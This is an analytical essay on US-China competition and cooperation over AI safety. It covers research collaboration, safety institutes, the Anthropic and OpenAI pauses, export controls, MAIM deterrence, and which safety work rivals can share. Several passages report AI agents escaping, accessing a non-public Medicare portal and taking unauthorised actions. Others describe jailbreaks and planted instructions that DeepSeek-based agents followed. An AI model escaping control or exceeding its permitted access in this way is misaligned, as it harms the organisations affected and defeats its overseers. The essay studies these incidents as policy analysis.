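Part of the decline is a result of China's growth. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) draws on nearly 500,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Over that period, American papers became more likely to have a Chinese co-author, while Chinese papers became slightly less likely to have an American one after 2017. Both can happen at once if joint papers increase faster than American output but more slowly than Chinese output.

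Research ties between the two countries also began to weaken well before the chip controls of 2022. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares the real links between countries with random networks in which each country has, on average, as many partners and as much joint work as in reality. Against that baseline, the United States and China diverged in both co-authorship and citations between 2000 and 2021. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds a similar pattern across the sciences, with a further fall in these links since 2015. Chinese scientists cite American work far more than Americans cite Chinese work, so American researchers are probably missing more of the other country's research.

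The share of papers at a leading machine-learning conference that involved collaboration between American and Chinese labs fell slightly from 2024 to 2025. Will Knight of WIRED used an AI coding tool to search 5,290 papers from the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). He found such collaboration in 141 of them, or 2.7%, compared with 134 of 4,497, or 3.0%, in 2024.

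The most direct evidence that politics reduced collaboration comes from the life sciences. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* cites a study by Jia and colleagues that found a marked drop in US-Chinese collaborations after the National Institutes of Health investigated hundreds of scientists in 2018, mostly over resources from China. That year the Justice Department also launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. ASPI notes that the downturn in technology research coincided with the initiative.

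*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) attributes a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to the rivalry. It cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that joint US-Chinese AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in the final year. Border closures during the pandemic would have slowed joint work that year anyway, which makes the rivalry's effect in this period harder to judge.

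A dispute over the AI conference NeurIPS in March 2026 is a clearer case. The Wire China reports that the organisers published a handbook that appeared to bar dozens of Chinese companies and institutions, because it linked to a broad database of organisations under US sanctions. They reversed the rule four days later, apologised, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then the China Association for Science and Technology had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott. It still refuses to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work.

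Scientists also avoid contacts that are legal. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Another American professor said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Visa restrictions contribute to this, but the flow of people has not stopped. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, conclude that American strength in AI still rests on Chinese talent.

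Political tension is therefore a likely cause of some of the lost collaboration. Commercial competition is a much less likely cause, since most of these papers come from open research. The effect on safety is less certain because the counts cover all AI research, and some of the lost joint papers might have made models more powerful without making them safer.

### The network of safety institutes

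Governments began setting up AI safety institutes after Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and an international network of them started work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, so the only standing forum where government testers compare methods left out the country with the second most capable models.

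China had no obvious body to send at the time. Its AI Safety and Development Institute, which is made up of existing organisations, made its debut three months later at a closed-door meeting during the Paris summit. An essay in The Cairo Review by someone who attended the meeting describes the institute's work on testing models as advanced, and argues that American policy on China has blocked any shared safety regime. The rivalry is the most plausible reason that China stayed outside the international network once it had an institute. But the essay also says the Trump administration was less interested in the institutes' work, which would have weakened the network even if China had joined.

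Several of the institutes have also changed their names. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets the switch from "safety" to "security" as a shift in focus from a shared danger to national advantage. Names are poor evidence of what testers do, and the renamed American centre still evaluates frontier models. But its priority is now national security, which makes its methods harder to share with China.

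### China as an argument against rules

In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI action plan, OpenAI asked for federal protection from state AI laws and warned that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans in Congress made a similar argument, and in May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. Senators from both parties wanted to keep state laws that protected children and artists, and did not accept that competition with China justified giving up those laws.

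Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who fought the moratorium because it would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating a federal law to replace theirs. The largest AI companies thus disagreed about whether the contest with China required less regulation.

President Trump tried again to override state AI laws by executive order in December 2025. The order describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, but it could not repeal those laws by itself. California had enacted SB 53, a law on frontier models, that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. According to Anthropic (2026), both laws require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. New proposals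 to override state laws were still circulating a year later.

Trump usually argues that American AI rules would benefit China, but in the third case he presented China as a fellow opponent of them. On 24 September 2026, hours before he met Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Xi then stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

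Five days later, Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord called for industry-wide steps similar to one Anthropic had taken alone, giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators without waiting for its American or Chinese competitors. Such access is probably a much smaller sacrifice for a company than a pause would be. But a company that insists on staying ahead of China has volunteered for it, which makes it hard to argue that the contest rules out safety measures in general.

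American officials and companies clearly use China as an argument against regulation, but this has not stopped the states from regulating. Congress has passed no general law on frontier safety, and the China argument may be part of the reason. Opponents also have domestic reasons, and companies would resist costly rules even if there were no Chinese AI. When the investor David Sacks attacked Amodei's proposals in August 2026 as a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the state office that issues driving licences), the dispute was partly about regulatory capture, the worry that big companies shape rules to keep out small ones. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and exempt smaller ones.

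China's own experience undermines the argument. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) finds that China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing innovation.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause the development and release of stronger models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment when it took effect on 24 February. It lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and, separately, more demanding measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but will not adopt alone.

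In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a race it expected, before a competitor had forced it to.

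Two of the remaining commitments show how much its caution depends on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a model able to speed up research dramatically, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it takes to make a strong case that the model is safe. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match them, and will delay until it can.

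The first of these is close to the race model in which a longer lead allows more safety. Neither distinguishes American competitors from Chinese ones, and the policy's explanation refers only to "developers". The passages on security fit China better. They recommend protecting model weights from the strongest attackers who have not joined a credible safety regime, so developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another.

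Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation and towards "AI competitiveness". Some safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to provide, since RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible". An executive quoted by Semafor put more weight on competition and saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

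The old promise was also weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since that would trigger expensive measures or even a pause. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real and note that Anthropic has not lowered any safeguard already in place, but they think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

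### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work anyway. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced a pause in training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

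Anthropic followed after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped work on new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job. Neither company stopped development altogether.

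According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited the pauses to Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that both companies had endorsed. A well-known AI commentator who posts as Roon hoped the companies would act next time before "any absurd loss of control events". The accidents probably explain the pauses better, because each pause followed one. The letter may have made pausing easier by reassuring each company that the other also took the problem seriously.

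On 30 November Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this time without an accident beforehand. The company had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

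Given those two gaps, a six-week delay could let OpenAI or Google overtake Anthropic but would not give a Chinese company the lead. A year's delay could do both. Domestic competition is therefore the more likely obstacle to the short pauses that companies have tried so far, while competition with China becomes a serious obstacle to the much longer pauses that some researchers want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

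Amodei's own explanations fit this division fairly well. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) blamed "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, moves on to coordination among companies in democracies, and leaves coordination with authoritarian governments until last. His November essay again describes commercial competition as a real danger, but his first reason for opposing a complete stop to AI development is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Some people cite China as a reason not to slow down at all. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

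It is debatable how much the November delay set Anthropic back. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime, though they think this is a slight underestimate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that if Anthropic kept this up, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise.

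So the delay is only modest evidence that a company can resist competitive pressure, but it is still hard to explain by rivalry alone. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because competitors might not wait. In November, it delayed a model even though those competitors were still only a few months away. Accidents that summer had changed its view of the danger. Earlier in the year, the company had suggested a coordinated slowdown modeled on nuclear arms control, but only if all the leading labs took part and could prove that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down".

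### How careful are Chinese developers?

China's government makes it harder for AI developers to cut corners, even if trailing the United States in a race gives them more reason to. Sheehan describes a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, backed by technical standards that experts from companies, universities and the state write together. The first rules were meant to control what AI could publish online. Later ones cover companion chatbots and labels for AI-generated content, and safeguards for AI agents are on the way. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* finds China more aggressive than the United States in adopting AI laws.

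However, a model can pass a test for politically sensitive answers and still help someone write a computer virus. Sheehan notes that research on frontier risks is newer in China than in the United States. A national standards committee published a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and a second version a year later gave more attention to loss of control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour.

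Outside tests have found weak safeguards in some Chinese models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their task. The centre belongs to the US government and has an interest in the result, and both companies and models have changed since then, but the gap is still too wide to dismiss.

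The Cairo Review says that DeepSeek's models lacked some of the guardrails that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with biological and other weapons, but that Anthropic had apparently tested DeepSeek's models and judged that they were not a risk. This does not show that the race with America caused the missing guardrails. DeepSeek may have had fewer people working on safeguards, or seen less need for them in a weaker model. A small company competing for users at home would also have reason to release quickly.

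Few American officials know much about any of this. Sheehan warns that leaders who know nothing about the other country's testing will assume it has abandoned safety in a reckless race. Such a mistake could lead American officials to oppose precautions even if Chinese developers were taking them.

### Simulated races

Almost all of this evidence is observational, so it can't show whether Anthropic would have kept its promise in 2026 if there had been no Chinese AI companies. Experiments and wargames could help, but there are few of them.

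Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which people act as the leaders of governments and AI companies and decide how to develop the technology. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races destabilised the simulated world, that company and national interests were hard to reconcile, and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

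The players' choices are informative because people react to one another in ways that equations leave out. But the researchers who designed the game also decided how dangerous its AI would be, and the findings rest on what facilitators noticed. Every player also had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one. A better test would give some teams a foreign competitor and others a domestic one with the same capabilities, and measure how long each team tested its AI before releasing it.

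## What is the case for competing rather than cooperating?

Few of the people who want the United States to stay ahead of China deny that a close race is dangerous. They argue that the United States should avoid one by getting far ahead. Anthropic warns in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) that a close race could weaken both safety testing and regulation, and it calls for a longer American lead to prevent this.

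### A lead as time for safety work

Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with perhaps three to nine now. With that lead, if an American lab made a large advance in 2028, China would not match it until 2029 or 2030.

In September Amodei wrote that he would use extra time for alignment work. He believes that an extra year or two of it, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown made little sense in 2023, he writes, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study the faults directly.

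Amodei said that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, as quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. With a lead of nine months, they could give up six months but not twelve. The present lead is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei would like, which helps explain why he pairs the slowdown with measures against China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The Commerce Department restricted remote access in a November rule.

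A lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it to slow down, which shortens the lead. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which would be unlikely if American companies were using much of it to wait. The paper says the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI, but it does not commit anyone to slowing down. Amodei's later essays propose a slowdown, and Anthropic's six-week delay is a small start.

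Others who value the lead oppose using any of it to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report in China's state-run Global Times. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that rules out slowing down however large the lead is, a longer lead gives no extra time for safety.

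The American advantage in compute is a better reason to think that the United States can wait. A lead in models disappears once a company has used it up, but a country with much more compute can build a new one. Parrack suggests that the United States could match China's pace of research with a fraction of its own chips, or use twice as much compute on research as China and slowly extend its lead. Suppose that China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts half of its unit into research, an American lab can match that with 0.5, leaving 8.5 units for running AI in businesses and the armed forces, 17 times the 0.5 that China has left. If three American labs each matched China's research, the United States would still have 15 times as much left as China.

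Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also starts from an American compute advantage of about ten to one. This weakens Johnson and Bessent's case, since a country with that much more compute has less need to hurry. The argument fails if China can steal the finished models, but Parrack thinks a slower pace would also give American labs time to improve their security.

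Lifland and his colleagues think safety needs far more time than any lead would give. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while also trying to slow China down. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how hard alignment is.

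Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. However, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

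The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a weaker country may join the leader in removing a shared danger, but is reluctant to accept limits that would keep it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to hand atomic energy over to an international agency, but it would have kept its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union refused. In 1963 the United States still had far more warheads, yet the two countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout around the world. They limited their long-range missiles only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

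### Do export controls buy time?

Anthropic regards chips as the main way to extend America's lead. Its executive Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor the United States could control. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, down from an already small fraction. Executives at Chinese labs say a shortage of chips is one of their main constraints. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying China with restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

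Critics reply that the controls encourage China to build a chip industry that the United States cannot restrict. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its big investment programmes, such as Made in China 2025, years before the controls. That is true, but these programmes also need customers, and the controls sent Huawei many that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. China has ordered few H200 chips, which suggests that it is serious about replacing American ones, though Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reports.

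In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) also object that the controls have pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of the chips they have. They think the controls have still slowed China overall, but are "only postponing the inevitable", because China will eventually have very powerful AI. Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs have become more efficient but doubts that this can make up for the shortage of chips, because researchers also need compute to discover efficient methods.

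Chip export controls have probably given the United States more time, but they will later leave China with a more independent chip industry. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform society by 2028, when Huawei will still be far behind. But if making AI safe takes until the late 2030s, the United States may have used up its leverage by the time it needs it most.

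The controls also affect how hostile the two countries are. Under the D/e rule of Armstrong and colleagues, a policy that makes the lead 50% longer and enmity 50% greater leaves the leader no safer. China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September essay, and some Chinese AI researchers dislike the idea of an American lead for their own reasons. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a viral blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. One post cannot establish what most Chinese researchers think, but this one shows how a lead intended to create time for caution can give a rival's engineers a reason to work faster.

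Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate because Chinese labs compete with it for customers. Shultz argues that distillation, which Anthropic presents as a threat to national security, is really a commercial concern. But distillation can also threaten security, because a copied model may lose the original's safeguards while keeping many of its abilities.

### An American lead as a defence

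Bessent argues for staying ahead because he thinks people are already using Chinese models to help carry out cyberattacks, and that better American models are the best defence. His argument does not depend on slowing down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei, who agrees that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Amodei thinks Chinese developers would take alignment risks that American companies are avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he writes, they could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

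Cybersecurity offers the best evidence for the argument. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. Anthropic says the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. A lead of a few months can be enough to find and fix many of them.

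The protection is incomplete, though. Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox later the same year. A repair protects only people who install it, and hospitals and water companies can take months or years to update their systems. An American lead also raises the level that Chinese developers can reach by distilling American models, so it can strengthen the models Bessent worries about if the labs don't guard against distillation.

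Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved American models. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics, and Parrack reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Being ahead of China did not prevent these incidents. If haste contributed to them, trying to get further ahead could cause more.

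Bauschard accepts that the United States needs to keep up in cyber defence and drones, but he asks what it means to "lead in AI". One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories. A lead matters for defence when one country can use a particular ability on a large scale before the other can counter it. Bessent's case is strongest when the aim is a specific ability, such as finding flaws in software. It is much harder to show that ranking higher in AI overall makes Americans safer.

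### Who gains from talking?

Sceptics in Washington suspect that Chinese officials might use talks on AI safety to press for looser export controls, or to learn how American companies test and protect their models, while giving little in return. The first suspicion has some basis. China used the first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in 2024, to object to American restrictions, and Fu Ying has blamed those restrictions for spoiling the chance to cooperate. From the Chinese point of view, the objection is to being asked to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold China back.

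*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites a former American official, Jeannette Chu, who argues that talks give Washington information too. Chu was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Although she worked on restricting technology, she calls dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". Without it, she says, Americans would find it harder to see where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. This matters for safety because a government that overestimates its rival is more likely to take unnecessary risks.

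But Chu also says that talks can help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese official who reads that has the same reason for distrust as the American sceptics. Both countries can gain from talks that they also use to gather intelligence, as American and Soviet negotiators did throughout the Cold War, but each will be careful about what it reveals.

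The sceptics' worry is mainly a reason to set the terms of the talks carefully. American negotiators can discuss accidents without offering chips in exchange, and can avoid subjects that would reveal too much about how to build stronger models. The Center for American Progress argues that, given how fast AI is advancing, failing to test whether China is willing to talk would be far more foolish than trying.

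### Deterrence instead of trust

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, to develop AGI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected rivals to sabotage such a project. They also thought that this threat could keep the peace, in roughly the way that the fear of nuclear retaliation did during the Cold War. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their reasoning goes like this:

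1. A country that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals. If it lost control of the system, it could endanger everyone. Other countries therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
2. They would not wait to find out. They could spy on the project, damage its training runs with covert cyberattacks, disable its power supply or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres.
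3. Such attacks are much easier than defending against them, because a frontier project depends on large, vulnerable sites.
4. Every government can work this out, so none tries to seize sole control of superintelligence. Restraint comes from fear of sabotage, and nobody has to trust a promise.

To make this stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. In the rest of their strategy, states would keep dangerous chips and models away from terrorists for their common security, but would still compete in areas such as drones, domestic chipmaking and the use of AI in the economy.

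The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the question of when a country must act. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until it has been attacked, and a nuclear missile attack is hard to mistake. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, based on a guess about what the rival's software will soon be able to do. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would struggle to judge this reliably. Data centres and chips are visible, but a breakthrough in algorithms may not be. A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack because of a false alarm.

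In Epoch AI's study of Horinger, satellite images were enough for a rough estimate of the site's computing power, but they could not show what the chips were training.

MAIM also conflicts with the security measures American companies want. Amodei and Parrack want to protect frontier labs much better against Chinese spies. But the threat of sabotage depends on those spies being able to see what the labs are doing and interfere if necessary. Strong protection against theft would therefore also weaken the Chinese threat that is supposed to restrain the United States.

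Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt that this kind of deterrence already exists. Amodei wrote in a September essay that AI had begun to help build its own successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. This process is the most likely to produce the runaway advantage that MAIM is meant to prevent. Beijing's public response to the essay was criticism from its commerce ministry. Covert sabotage could have happened without anyone outside government knowing, but American companies do not seem to have slowed down for fear of it.

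Even an uncertain threat of sabotage might discourage an open attempt to dominate the world with AI. It would be far less useful against a gradual race between companies, because no single step would be worth starting a war over.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman had already argued against a crash programme in *The Manhattan Trap*, saying that a race raises the risks of war, loss of control and damage to democracy. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. But the same assumptions make the race self-defeating, because a rational rival that sees the other country nearing such an advantage will consider attacking first. Even a victory would give a few people in the winning country enormous power.

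The assumption that AI would give one country a decisive advantage is open to doubt. China has nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, and an advanced AI model would not disarm them unless it led to new ways of finding or intercepting them. Bauschard notes that AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Anthropic itself says that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. If the advantage is smaller than Katzke and Futerman assume, a war to prevent an American victory is less likely, but the case for a crash programme is also weaker.

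China's conduct doesn't fit well with the assumption that governments understand the stakes, since Beijing has rationed the American chips it would need to sprint to superintelligence. A government that doesn't believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage has little reason to attack American data centres. The argument is weaker if the United States races and China doesn't notice in time. However, China could change its mind quickly. Brundage and Werner thought in April 2025 that Beijing did not yet see AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, but that it might if the United States pursued AI mainly for military supremacy. Beijing could then speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or merge its AI companies into a single national champion. Bauschard makes a similar point about a very large American lead, which could make Chinese leaders think they were running out of time to act.

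The claim that racing makes loss of control more likely has the best support, from the game theory and the incidents of 2026. It applies mainly to a close race, because a country two years ahead has time to be careful if it chooses to be.

The danger to democracy is harder to weigh, because people on both sides of the argument appeal to it. Anthropic fears that AI will let authoritarian governments carry out surveillance and repression without the help of large numbers of people. Needing that help has limited their power in the past. The same change would remove a check on an American president or company that controlled superintelligence. A secret national programme would make this worse by hiding what was happening from courts and legislators. But someone who thinks the alternative is Chinese domination may still consider the risk worth taking.

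Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint to winning. Whether they are right depends on how officials judge the risks of racing and of losing. An official who thinks the winner of a race has a good chance of destroying everyone, including itself, would prefer mutual restraint, but one who considers that chance small and Chinese victory almost as bad as extinction would not. Katzke and Futerman therefore have a strong case against a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does, but a weaker one against keeping a moderate lead for defence and bargaining, since people can support such a lead without believing in a decisive victory.

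### Competing and cooperating at once

Brundage and Werner think the United States can keep competing with China while working with it against shared dangers. They point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed for nuclear dominance and sold reactors to developing countries, but also signed arms control treaties, tried to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons and set up crisis hotlines. They want American leaders to assure Beijing that they do not intend to use AI to destabilise its rule. They also suggest that the United States pay for work that benefits everyone, such as repairing flaws in widely used open-source software.

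Several of the strongest supporters of an American lead have come close to this position. In November Amodei described his plan for dealing with China as coordination on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for agreeing to set up the AI incident channel. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent argued for staying ahead of Chinese labs. He also defended an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions, saying it had "nothing to do with competition".

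Safety cooperation is easier to separate from the contest when an agreement reduces neither country's capabilities. A hotline does not slow anyone's research, and neither government wants AI to start a war by itself. An agreement to slow down would be much harder to separate, because it would determine how far behind China remained. Brundage and Werner expect the two countries would have to verify such commitments by tracking the use of computing power. The United States can track American chips partly through export licences and sales records, but it has no such records for Huawei's. The more China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own, the more the United States would depend on Chinese cooperation to check a deal.

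## What safety work can rivals share?

American and Chinese researchers could develop ways to verify compliance with an AI agreement before their governments negotiate one. They could also compare tests, write common standards, or tell each other about faults in their models. All of this work would reveal some information to the other country, and some kinds would reveal much more than others.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to which safety work rivals could share. Sharing is difficult because safety research can make AI more powerful as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model more likely to do what its users want, which helps with safety but also makes the model more useful.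 A country that shared such a technique would therefore also help its rival build a better product.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues look for four risks in any joint project:

1. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps the country doing the sharing. This matters most to whoever is ahead.
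3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who want to know how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a power grid have to know where the grid is weak.
4. It could give a partner an opening to cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

They then rate four kinds of work against these risks. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written standards and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves.

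| Kind of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

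Verification and protocols suit rivals best on these ratings, though Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out the other two. Evaluations do worse partly because testers have to find ways to get a model's best performance, and the same methods improve the model for everyone. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would also help a weapons programme measure its progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

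The ratings are judgements, and they leave out benefits. Protocols are rated safest because they mostly contain what both countries already know, which also limits how much either can learn from them. None of the paper's 22 authors listed a Chinese employer, so the ratings may miss some of what China would fear. For example, a Chinese official might consider verification riskier than the table suggests, because a count of China's chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working.

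### Checking a limit on computing power

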